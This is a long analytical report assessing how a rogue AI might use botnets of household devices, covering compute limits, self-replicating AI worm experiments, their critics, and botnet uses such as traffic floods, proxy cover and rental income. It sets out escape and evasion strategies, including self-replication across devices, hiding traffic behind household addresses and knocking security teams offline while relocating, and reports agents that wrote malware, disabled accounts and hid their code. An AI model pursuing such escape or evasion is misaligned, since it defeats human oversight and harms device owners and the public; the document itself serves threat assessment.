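Training is harder to spread over many machines than inference. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that chips training a model analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the model's weights and share that update with all the others, several times a second. This is difficult even in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* reports that adding chips to a run increases the data that has to move each second. With present technology, this would make runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ operations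 inefficient if they had to finish within three months.

Training over the internet is nevertheless a growing field. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own distant data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. A household fleet would be an extreme case of the latter, with far weaker computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that there is no core technical obstacle to training with volunteers, though it accepts that internet links are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data centre. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this claim, but it has since trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

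Epoch AI, which has no such stake, came to a similar view of the technical problem. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size by the most straightforward method, over home connections of 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. Developers have found ways to train while exchanging far less data, and Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet was probably feasible. But it doubted that anyone outside the big companies could assemble enough computing power to do so this decade. The largest models trained over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used.

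A fleet of household devices lacks computing power. At their combined theoretical maximum of 10¹⁷ operations a second, two million TV boxes could do about 9 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, slightly more than the largest training run done over the internet. A frontier model of 2025 took roughly a thousand times as much computing as such internet runs, or between 6 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The fleet would need between 19 and 190 years to do that many, even with every box always on and no time lost to communication.

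The true figure would be much worse. According to Epoch AI, going from one participating machine to eight wastes about as much as dividing the computing power by 1.5. It extrapolated this pattern to a factor of six for 10,000 machines. The same extrapolation gives about 17 for two million machines, but that is so far beyond the experiments that it shows little more than the direction of the effect. Training would also take more memory on each box than inference, because the box has to store intermediate results and proposed changes to the parameters as well as the parameters.

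Growth in internet training doesn't change this conclusion much, because it comes from people and companies contributing much more powerful machines than those in the fleet. The computing used in these projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that the two would meet in five and a half years if both trends held, and estimated that the fast growth in internet training could last three to six years, so it may end before then. Templar, the largest active network that Epoch AI found, was achieving 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, nine times the fleet's theoretical maximum, but was still about 300 times smaller than a frontier data centre.

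A rogue AI would also have little reason to train a model small enough for a fleet to handle. INTELLECT-1, one of the largest models trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that it is about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter open-weight model released around the same time. Downloading the smaller model takes minutes. Making small adjustments to an existing model would require much less computing than training one from scratch, so a fleet might be able to help with that.

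### The fleet and the world's AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimated that about 16 million of these were in operation, or 12 million if installation took longer than assumed. Two million TV boxes can do as much arithmetic as 50 H100s, which is about 1/400,000 of the total sold.

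The stock is certainly larger now. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 16 million H100-equivalents that companies had sold by the third quarter of 2025 would grow to roughly 40 million by autumn 2026, and a fleet of two million boxes would hold little more than a millionth of the world's AI computing power.

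The fleet's share is again larger when measured by memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second, with a range of 68 to 75 million. Two million boxes can read 17,000, or about one part in 4,000. The uncertainty about the world total is small compared with the uncertainty about the boxes. Even this share is probably shrinking. The 4.6-fold growth in Li's title refers to the capacity to run AI agents, and by that measure the world's chips are improving faster than their arithmetic alone would suggest.

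Single companies and sites also have far more computing power than the fleet. OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, 34,000 times the fleet's arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents by July 2026. Matching that would take about 44 billion TV boxes, more than five for every person on Earth. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) covers just one supplier, which makes Google's AI chips. At its shipment rate in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom takes three or four minutes to deliver as much arithmetic as the whole fleet has.

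Given these comparisons, household devices are very unlikely to shift the balance of computing power between a rogue AI and the companies or governments trying to stop it. The fleet could still be of some use to an AI that has lost all its other computers, since a single box could keep a small enough model running.

### What mining and volunteer computing suggest

Criminals have had a commercial reason to use the processors in infected devices for years, because they could mine cryptocurrency with them. Bitcoin miners compete by making enormous numbers of guesses at the answer to a numerical puzzle, and over time each miner's income is proportional to its share of the guesses. A guess takes very roughly 5,000 simple operations, so two million TV boxes running at full speed could make about 20 trillion guesses a second.

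That is a negligible amount for Bitcoin mining. Epoch AI cites a mining company's estimate that specialised equipment making a billion billion guesses a second costs $30 million to build. At that price, $600 worth of equipment would match the two million boxes. The whole network makes about 943 billion billion guesses a second and earns some 450 new bitcoins a day, so the fleet's share would be about 0.00001 of a bitcoin a day. At an assumed price of $100,000 per bitcoin, the whole fleet would earn about one dollar a day.

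Bitcoin is the least favourable currency to mine on infected devices, since its miners use chips that do nothing else. Some other currencies suit ordinary processors better and would presumably pay more. Even so, botnet operators mainly sell the use of the devices' internet connections. If the processors had been worth more, somebody would probably have built the business around them instead. This is only indirect evidence about AI, because a rogue AI might value a place to run even where a criminal saw no profit.

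Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, is the best precedent for getting large amounts of computing power from household devices. It peaked in 2020, when many people joined to help with COVID-19 research. Epoch AI gives the peak as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, that rate would add up to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to what developers used to train GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus.

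However, the Folding@home volunteers contributed PCs, many with powerful graphics cards. A good gaming card of the time could do about 10 trillion operations a second, the same as about 200 TV boxes, so about 10,000 such cards would match the two-million-box fleet. The project's peak was about 24 times the fleet's theoretical maximum. The volunteers had also chosen to leave their computers running, and the project could split its work into pieces that needed little communication with one another. Folding@home shows that home computers can together supply enormous computing power, but matching its peak would take nearly 50 million TV boxes running at full speed.

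## What experiments show about AI models running and spreading on cheap devices

A fleet's processors are useful to a rogue AI only if a model can work on them, and there is now some experimental evidence on whether one can. On 12 October 2026 Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for risky behaviour, published a post reporting several tests. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) described the post as apparently the first attempt to explain how the botnet in Amodei's essay might come about. The tests used different models on different hardware, and no single system did everything that a self-spreading AI would have to do.

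### A 26-billion-parameter model on 15 TV boxes

To test whether such cheap hardware could run a fairly capable model, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. They split a version of Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, among them. Each box had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (2026). Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

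At 0.39 tokens a second, the model writes fewer than 20 words a minute, or about 34,000 tokens a day. That is too slow for a chatbot, but a worm has no user waiting for an answer. The speed still matters because an agent does a task by writing out its reasoning and commands and reading the results, which can take tens of thousands of tokens. Stanciuc (2026), reporting on the research in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, wrote that spreading would probably take a day or more per copy, which is about what this speed implies.

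So $825 worth of household hardware can run a model of this size. Using captured boxes would be harder, because hardly any home has 15 of them and the group would have to span many homes. Delay might be a smaller problem than boxes dropping offline. If each handover from one box to the next took 20 milliseconds, 15 handovers would add 0.3 seconds to the roughly 2.6 seconds each token already takes. But if every box had a 99% chance of staying online through any given hour (an invented but generous figure), all 15 would stay online for an hour 86% of the time, and for a whole day only about 3% of the time.

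Each copy of a mid-sized model needs 15 boxes, so two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies, all of them slow. According to Stanciuc, the research put the computing power of a Kimwolf-sized fleet at about 40 H100s. This is close to the theoretical arithmetic speed of two million ordinary boxes, which would match 50 H100s. The estimate comes from a company that was warning about such fleets and had no obvious reason to understate their power.

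### Getting a model to work on unfamiliar devices

Zhou and Freeman tested set-up, the work of getting a model to run on a machine that nobody has prepared for it. A model with 9 billion parameters did this on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. They see this as an advantage over ordinary malware, whose author has to provide for each kind of device in advance. A worm containing a model could work out how to run on a new kind of device after reaching it.

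That ability would help least with the devices that criminals find easiest to capture. Malicious software that works on one brand of cheap TV box often works on many, and Mirai spread widely with a short, fixed list of passwords. An adaptable worm would gain more from other products, such as ovens and heating controls, where each model may be too rare for criminals to bother with. Those products are also less likely to have enough memory for an AI model, so the worm might infect more devices without gaining more places to run the model.

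Success on eight types of hardware does not mean reliable success. Nolan reported that small models succeeded at the researchers' set-up task 45% of the time in the first generation. When each generation left notes on what it had learned for later copies, the success rate rose to 84% in the best later generation. This may be the study's most interesting result, because the models improved without further training. A real worm's copies would need a way to pass such notes along, and they would meet a wider variety of devices than the test included.

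A worm can spread even at success rates that would be too low for most commercial software, such as 45% or 84%. It grows as long as the average copy produces more than one working successor before somebody removes it. If set-up were the only obstacle, a copy with a 45% success rate would produce an average of 1.35 successors in three attempts. Reuters likewise reported, from Anthropic's post, that the network could keep growing if infected devices infected enough others, though more slowly than some conventional malware.

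Besides the difficulty of set-up, errors compound when a model has to do several things in a row. If copying took five steps of equal difficulty, a model that got each one right 84% of the time would complete all five in about 42% of attempts. At 45% per step, it would complete them in fewer than 2%. The number of steps is invented, but compounding errors may explain why Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps and still made mistakes when they attempted the whole process.

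The 9-billion-parameter model is too big for one of the $55 boxes. It takes up 9 GB at one byte per parameter. Even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it needs 4.5 GB, which is more than the box's total memory. A single box could at best hold a smaller model, and there is no reason to assume it could also do the set-up work.

### Copying across eight emulated devices

The test that came closest to a worm used eight cloud computers running software that imitates an Android device. The researchers closed this network off from the internet and planted a worm on one machine. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and get a working AI model running on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the process, though Zhou and Freeman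 write that stronger models can do so too.

GLM-5.2 succeeded in four out of five trials, which shows that it can do the whole task under these conditions, and fairly often. But five trials are too few to conclude that its success rate is 80%. If the trials were independent, the result is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

The imitation devices also made the worm's task easier by accepting connections without a login. For this reason, the researchers call their result an upper bound on real-world success. A missing login is fairly realistic for the cheapest TV boxes, given how many unprotected Android devices Synthient found, but not for most other household devices. In a real home, the worm would also have to get past the router.

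A more serious limit is that the emulated devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it directed the copying from a separate server, as The Dispute Index notes. The model copied onto each device was therefore not the one that directed the copying. If someone had switched off the server after the eighth device, the eight copied models would have kept running, but nothing in the test suggests that any of them could have spread to a ninth.

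GLM-5.2 commanded the botnet rather than running on it. Rob T. Lee's point about the leash applies fully here, because defenders who find the server can stop the spread. For the worm to work without that server, the model directing it would have to fit on the captured devices. The TV-box test suggests that a model of 26 billion parameters could fit on groups of 15 devices, but Zhou and Freeman found that models of that size could not yet complete the process.

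A worm that ran its model on TV boxes would also be slower, generating something like the 0.39 tokens a second measured in the first test, whereas a server can run a large model at many tokens a second. The researchers expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would reach two million in about nine weeks, as long as nobody removed it from any device and it didn't run out of easy targets.

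Nine weeks is slow compared with Mirai but not with Kimwolf, which took three to five months to pass two million devices, depending on which reported starting date is right. But Kimwolf had a head start from Aisuru, and if an AI worm needed days to make each copy, ordinary malware would already have infected many of the boxes, because it spreads faster without a model to copy.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

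Zhou and Freeman calculated that if small open-weight models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. They call this a rough estimate. They say small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after.

Extrapolating a trend for eleven weeks is much less risky than extrapolating it for several years, and other results also point to rapid progress. In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published tests in which models tried to break into computers and set up working copies there, a task much like the one in Anthropic's forecast. Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, succeeded in 33% of attempts. An older Qwen model more than four times as large, with 122 billion parameters, succeeded in 6% to 19%, depending on the test.

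Palisade's result is also slightly at odds with the finding that small models can't yet complete the process, because a 27-billion-parameter model had apparently done so five months earlier. The most likely explanation is the hardware. Palisade's target machines must have been powerful enough to run a model of that size, while Anthropic's models had to get one working on imitation household devices with little memory. If that is right, it may be harder for a small model to make a cheap device useful than to break into a more powerful computer, and household devices would be partly protected by their weak hardware.

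Larger open-weight models have improved since October. GLM-5.3 was able to compromise the Firefox web browser, according to a one-line item in the 5 November newsletter *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This suggests that open models are getting better at hacking, which affects how easily an AI could get into well-protected devices. It matters little for the forecast, which concerns models small enough to run on poor hardware.

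The forecast's deadline is the end of December, and a model could meet it without any worm appearing. The model would have to match GLM-5.2 on a test that has no logins and uses imitation devices and an outside server, so the new result would involve the same simplifications. In this research, "small" means 30 billion parameters or fewer, which is small for a language model but took 15 TV boxes to run. A worm that ran a complete copy of itself on each box would need a competent model several times smaller still, and the forecast gives no date for that.

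*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an informal trial of a model of that size. Adrian Saxton, who writes about AI security, put the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the small home computer that controls part of his house. The computer has 4 GB of memory, the same as Anthropic's TV boxes, and the compressed model fitted easily, taking up 768 MB. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model obeyed the rules, but it read "about a third" as 33 and tried to control a garage light that was not on the list and that his garage does not have.

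Gemma 3's report of success with a light that did not exist matters here because a worm has to detect whether its last action worked. A model that made the same mistake while spreading would often report copies it had not made. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one evening with one model, and Gemma 3 is older than the model Anthropic used. Small models will improve, and the ones that fit on a single box may eventually avoid such errors. At present, a model that a TV box can hold is far less capable than a model that came close to spreading in Anthropic's tests.

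### What the critics objected to

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and chief executive of the software company CIQ, made the most detailed criticism. He wrote on X that the experiments had shown no self-replication, hacking or agency. As Nolan reported, he pointed out that the researchers' own testing software had launched the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, and it had still failed to demonstrate what the headline claimed. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index.

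Kurtzer is right that the programs did no hacking in the replication test. This matters less for household devices than for almost any other target, because criminals have been capturing them by the million for years without AI. Nobody knew whether a model could do something with such a device after getting in, and Anthropic tested that. Because the test left out the break-in, its result is a poor guide to how a worm would fare against banks or hospitals, but a better one for the cheapest TV boxes.

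His objection about agency concerns whether a model would spread without being told to, whereas the study was suited to testing whether it could. A model that spreads when told to has the ability to spread, and a person could give a real worm the same instruction. But Anthropic's warning was about a rogue AI, so it matters whether a model would ever start spreading on its own, and the experiments provide no evidence that it would.

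ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* provides a little evidence from a different setting. It describes a test, reported in August 2026, in which several agents each had to translate the same system from Python into a different programming language, unaware that the others existed. When they noticed that something was interfering with their work, they wrote self-replicating malware to attack one another, within four hours. They also disabled user accounts and tried to hide their code. Apparently nobody had told them to do this. However, the malware copied only itself, not the models behind the agents. The agents were also fighting over a single virtual machine, which is very different from a worm spreading between household devices.

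The point about the testing software is harder to judge. The objection is weak if the software started only the first copy, because every worm needs someone or something to do that. If it also had to start the later copies, then every copy depended on the researchers. The separate server raises a similar problem, and Kurtzer's claim that there was no self-replication is strongest here, because GLM-5.2 did not reproduce itself on any of the eight devices. The devices were also cloud machines, so the study demonstrated the complete process only with the help of data centres, although its title includes the phrase "without access to a datacenter".

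Zhou and Freeman had conceded much of this in the paper. They called the replication result an upper bound, explained why the directing model ran elsewhere, and wrote that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters also noted that Anthropic had warned of future worms breaking into data centres to grow faster, but that the experiments had not demonstrated replication through commercial data centres. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether tests like these justify Anthropic's warning, and less about what happened in them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, seems reasonable in taking the post as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

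The findings about hardware and set-up hold up despite the criticism. Cheap boxes ran a mid-sized model, and a 9-billion-parameter model got inference working on most of the hardware it encountered. The claim that current models can carry out every step also holds up, but only for open devices and with a large model on a server. The claim that a small model could soon spread by itself across real household devices is still a forecast. It is plausible, given how fast small models have improved, but it depends on at least three things that these tests did not combine: a small model directing the process, real devices doing the computing, and access that the researchers had not arranged in advance.

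### Worms with better computers to run on

Two other studies from 2026 gave their models access to stronger machines, and the models went further. In June, researchers in Toronto and Cambridge reported that an AI worm reached an average of about 20 of the 33 machines on a network over 15 runs and seven days. Some of the machines were too weak to do the worm's reasoning, so machines with graphics chips did it for them.

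This division of labour is probably a better picture of how an AI would use household devices than 15 TV boxes slowly passing a model between them. Each weak device gives the worm another place to act from for very little effort. But the devices don't make it any more intelligent, and if defenders cut off the machines with graphics chips, the worm loses its ability to adapt, which was the reason for putting an AI in it. GLM-5.2 depended on its server in the same way. In both studies, ten times as many weak devices would not have made the AI any harder to stop by cutting off the machines that ran the model.

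Palisade's tests, which included no household devices, showed the steepest improvement. Each model had to break into a computer, install what a copy of itself needed to run, and launch that copy, which then moved on to the next target. The models tested included three versions each of OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, along with Alibaba's Qwen (Euronews, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Anthropic's model of a year earlier. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%, the same as the much smaller Qwen 3.6.

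The rise is impressive partly because the models faced the same kind of task throughout. A year before, the best models were much less capable. *RepliBench*, the AI Security Institute's set of 86 tasks in 20 families, found in 2025 that five leading models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of solving a task at least once in ten tries in 15 of the families, but in only 9 families when the tasks were at their hardest. Models could already write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require.

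The 81% needs two qualifications. First, Palisade had planted security flaws in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the results might look far less scary in a real company with even moderate monitoring. Second, Palisade's Claude and GPT agents presumably had no access to their own weights, so they had to install an open-weight model instead of copying themselves. Only a model like Qwen could have copied itself.

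Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, went much further, warning that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could steal its own weights and copy itself to thousands of computers. The security experts who spoke to Live Science doubted this, mainly because the largest models run to hundreds of gigabytes, and moving that much data around a monitored company network would look suspicious.

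That objection gets weaker as capable models get smaller. At one byte per parameter, Qwen 3.6 takes up 27 GB, which a typical home connection could upload in about an hour. An hour of uploading at full speed is still unusual for a TV box, and Stanciuc reported Anthropic's view that internet providers could detect large files moving between devices that do not normally communicate. But nobody monitors most home networks the way a company monitors its own, so the experts' objection applies more to offices than to homes.

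The models that spread best in these experiments ran on proper computers, and an AI with that much skill could use it to get more of them. Zhou and Freeman call data-centre chips the clear, high-value target for such malware. A rogue AI would rely on TV boxes only if it could not get or keep anything better. Running on 15 boxes at 0.39 tokens a second, it could do very little reasoning before somebody unplugged one of them.

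## What an infected fleet offers as a network: traffic, cover and income

An AI running on servers elsewhere could benefit a good deal from household devices without running any part of itself on them. Criminals and governments capture such devices mainly for their internet connections, which they use to flood targets with traffic and to disguise where other traffic comes from. Many operators make their money by renting the devices out.

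### The record flood

In November 2025 Aisuru and Kimwolf sent 31.4 terabits (trillion bits) of data a second at a target that Cloudflare protected, which was then the largest denial-of-service attack any company had disclosed. It lasted 35 seconds, and Cloudflare's systems blocked it automatically, according to *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026).

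Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* estimates that the two botnets together had 1 to 4 million infected devices. If all of them took part, each had to send only 8 to 31 megabits a second, well below the 60 megabits a typical home connection can upload. Over 35 seconds, each device would have sent 34 to 137 megabytes, about as much data as a few minutes of video. The owner might have noticed a brief slowdown or nothing at all.

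Some devices would have been off or busy with other work during the record attack. XLab saw 450,000 addresses take part in a different Kimwolf attack that month. If the record attack had used the same number, each address would have had to send about 70 megabits a second, which is more than many home connections can manage. The record attack therefore probably involved more devices or unusually fast connections.

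A fleet works far better as a source of traffic than as a computer. Unlike devices that run a language model together, devices that flood a website don't depend on one another, so losing one reduces the traffic only very slightly.

### Who can withstand a flood

Some of these attacks have caused outages. In August 2024 Aisuru attacked Steam and Perfect World, the platforms that distributed the Chinese game *Black Myth: Wukong*. APNIC's *Botnets never die* (2025) describes attacks that were timed for peak gaming hours in different time zones, lasted several hours each and affected hundreds of servers in 13 regions. Another botnet of household devices, Rapper Bot, knocked Twitter/X offline in March 2025, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

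Attacks can also disrupt the internet providers that serve the infected homes. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) quoted Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout, who wrote that outgoing attacks of more than 1.5 terabits a second had caused serious trouble for several broadband providers. Some of their routers had hardware failures, and customers with no infected device lost service because of attack traffic from their neighbours' cameras.

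Large protection companies can absorb much more. In a campaign that began on 19 December 2025, Aisuru and Kimwolf launched 902 very large attacks on Cloudflare and its customers, an average of 53 a day. The biggest reached 24 terabits a second. Cloudflare reports that it stopped them all and that by the third quarter of 2026 its network had a capacity of 500 terabits a second, about 16 times the size of the record attack.

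Cloudflare also warns that the botnet could disconnect entire nations. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound frightening, but the warning isn't absurd. KrebsOnSecurity judged that attacks of nearly 30 terabits a second were well beyond what most internet destinations could handle. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends largely on who protects the target. An AI with Kimwolf's devices could probably knock a small company offline or overload a regional internet provider, but it would have much more trouble with a major cloud service.

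Attacks above 1 terabit a second have become less common. Cloudflare counted 805 in the second quarter of 2026 and 251 in the third, and suggested that the police action against the four big botnets might be the reason. The timing doesn't fit very well, since the police acted in March, before the 805 attacks. Botnets of household devices can still carry out long attacks. One in August, using the Mirai malware, lasted 49.7 hours.

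### Outages without lasting concessions

Criminals have tried to use traffic floods to coerce victims, with modest results. Rapper Bot's operators asked for $5,000 in cryptocurrency to leave a network alone, according to XLab's *Botnets Never Die*. The Justice Department attributes more than 300,000 attack commands to Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad combined, and says some victims reported losses and repair costs in the tens of thousands of dollars. Some of Kimwolf's victims lost more than $1 million, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). But these losses don't show how much the attackers gained, and the public record of these botnets contains no sign of a government or large company giving in for long.

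Kimwolf's operators also tried and failed to intimidate the people investigating them. Hours after Synthient and KrebsOnSecurity exposed the botnet in January 2026, a flood of traffic hit Synthient's website and the operators published personal details of its founder, Brundage. Someone using the alleged operator's nickname later claimed responsibility for at least two false emergency reports meant to send police after Brundage. He kept working on the case, and the Justice Department thanked Synthient for its help when the suspect was arrested.

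A rogue AI might gain more from a short outage than an extortionist does. An extortionist needs the victim to pay, but an AI might only need to keep a security team offline for an hour while it moved to other servers. It would also not fear prison, whereas human operators choose their targets partly to avoid the police. Rapper Bot's alleged operators made sure never to attack KrebsOnSecurity, and Paganini reports that Aisuru's operators avoided government and military targets. Kimwolf did hit addresses belonging to the US Defense Department, and the department's investigators then took up the case.

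That example also suggests why an AI might hold back. A record-breaking flood would attract attention, which would be especially dangerous for an AI that survives by going unnoticed. A flood also can't stop a data centre's staff from switching off the machine that runs the AI, and it might overload the home connections the AI uses to command its fleet.

The AI would still need command servers. Lumen, a large American network operator, has blocked traffic to more than 550 servers used by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets since early October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). The botnets' operators kept finding new servers, but in January several people associated with the botnets complained in a chat group that they couldn't find reliable hosting, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported. An AI could search for hosting more patiently than they did.

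### Borrowing a household's address

When a residential proxy passes a customer's traffic through a TV box in another country, the websites the customer visits receive the box's address instead of the customer's. Companies use such services legitimately, for example to compare prices in different places, and criminals use them to make fraud and break-ins look like ordinary browsing. Website operators are reluctant to block the addresses because real people use them too.

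In January 2026 Google and its partners took over the web domains of IPIDEA, then the largest residential proxy network, and removed its software from people's phones. IPIDEA sold access under 13 brand names, and Google removed hundreds of apps containing IPIDEA's software, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*.

In one week of January, Google saw more than 550 of the hacking groups it tracks using IPIDEA's addresses, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* lists break-ins to companies' cloud services and internal systems among the uses. Some groups may have reached the addresses through a different company, because proxy companies resell one another's capacity. Either way, hundreds of groups wanted household connections even though they presumably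 had their own computers.

John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told The Hacker News (2026) that Google had "pulled the rug out from under a global marketplace". By July, when it was acting against the NetNut network, Google (2026) was more cautious, explaining that proxy operators who lose their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it. NetNut had at least 2 million devices, and 316 groups of attackers appeared to have used it in a single week in June. KrebsOnSecurity reports that NetNut's owner is listed on the Nasdaq, so this trade extends beyond criminal forums.

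### How states use household devices

China's state hackers have plenty of ordinary computers, so their interest in old routers suggests that the routers offer something besides computing power. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), a joint advisory from Britain's NCSC, the FBI, the NSA, CISA and others, describes a major shift in recent years. Chinese groups used to obtain their own servers for each purpose, but most now route their activity through large networks of infected devices, which Chinese security companies often build and maintain for them.

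Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, used the KV Botnet while it planted the means for future attacks inside critical infrastructure. The botnet consisted mainly of Cisco and Netgear routers that no longer received security updates. Flax Typhoon, another state group, spied through Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 home and office routers, cameras, video recorders and other devices in 2024. A Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, ran Raptor Train. The EU later imposed sanctions on the company over attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states, according to Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026).

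These networks undermine one of the oldest defences, blocking a list of known hostile addresses. The traffic usually comes from a device in the target's region, so it looks local. Several groups may share one network, and its devices keep changing as owners update or replace them. By the time an address is listed, the attackers may have stopped using it, and blocking it might cut off an innocent household.

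In a more recent case, QTFY, a contractor with ties to China's Ministry of State Security, used infected household devices to disguise its traffic rather than for computing. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, reports that the group's system for finding weak websites ran mainly on leased servers outside China and handled more than two million tasks on a single day in 2024. The household devices belonged to a separate system, together with commercial proxies and cloud addresses.

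A rogue AI would probably divide the work the same way, and it might benefit from the cover more than human hackers do. Human groups are short of skilled people, while an AI that could run thousands of copies of itself would have plenty of workers. But their traffic would all appear to come from the same few data centres. Routing it through a fleet of household devices could make each copy look like a different person in a different home. Companies that scrape websites already spread simple automated requests across proxies for this reason. AI agents could do much more with separate identities, such as holding accounts and dealing with people over weeks.

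This cover hides the address and little else. It does not hide the AI from the companies that host it or provide its model. Even QTFY, a state contractor, was caught when the American agencies linked its disguise network to its own staff and to Chinese government personnel in four parts of China.

An AI could also rent this kind of cover cheaply. Maskify, a seller that Synthient linked to Kimwolf, charged 30 cents per gigabyte. A gigabyte of plain text is roughly a thousand long novels, so an AI that mostly exchanged text would pay very little. But it would need a way to pay and a willing seller. Bright Data and Oxylabs, two of the largest providers, require customers to identify themselves, for example on a video call, though most of their competitors are less strict. An AI that controlled the devices itself would not have to pay or find a seller, but it would have to maintain the network.

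### What the connections earn

Renting out proxies seems to be a better business than selling attacks. Public estimates of what attacks earn are scarce, but KrebsOnSecurity described proxy rental, which Aisuru moved into in 2025, as quieter, more lucrative and more sustainable. Demand for proxies is strong partly because AI companies want data from websites that restrict automated access, and the firms that collect it use residential proxies to look like ordinary visitors.

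Court cases give some idea of the income. The Justice Department's *Botnet Dismantled in International Operation, Russian and Kazakhstani Administrators Indicted* alleges that four men sold access to infected routers for $9.95 to $110 a month through two websites, Anyproxy and 5socks. The department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* describes a larger business, which used home PCs instead of household devices. The most recent figures, from The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026), concern GreedyRat, a botnet of Android TV boxes that XLab exposed on 30 November 2026.

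| Operation | What it rented out | Reported income | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyproxy and 5socks | Over 7,000 proxies on infected routers | Over $46 million in about 20 years | About $190,000 |
| 911 S5 | Millions of home PCs | About $99 million, 2018 to July 2022 | About $1.8 million |
| GreedyRat | Over 100,000 TV boxes active daily | About 500,000 RMB a month | About $70,000 |

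GreedyRat makes money from legitimate companies. Businesses such as Pawns.app and Honeygain pay people to share their home connections. A typical infected box runs six to eight of these companies' programs, and the payments go to the botnet's operator instead of the box's owner. In July, one pool of 100,000 devices on Pawns.app earned about $4,500, or 4.5 cents per device. The companies pay about $0.20 per gigabyte, so each device relayed an average of about 225 megabytes that month, which few owners would notice.

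XLab's monthly total also includes income from clicking on advertisements, reselling proxies and renting out the boxes as remotely controlled Android devices. Divided among 100,000 devices, it comes to about 70 cents each. But one account's statistics showed more than 450,000 active devices in September, which would make it about 16 cents each. The total is uncertain because the accounts that XLab linked to the group had earned just over 2 million RMB altogether. That is about four months' income at the estimated rate, but the botnet has probably existed for at least four years. XLab may have missed many accounts, or the business may have grown recently.

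At those rates, a fleet of two million devices would earn about $300,000 to $1.4 million a month from renting out its connections, or roughly $10,000 to $47,000 a day. Mining Bitcoin on the same devices would earn about one dollar a day. Even if a different cryptocurrency paid a thousand times as much, renting out the connections would be far more profitable.

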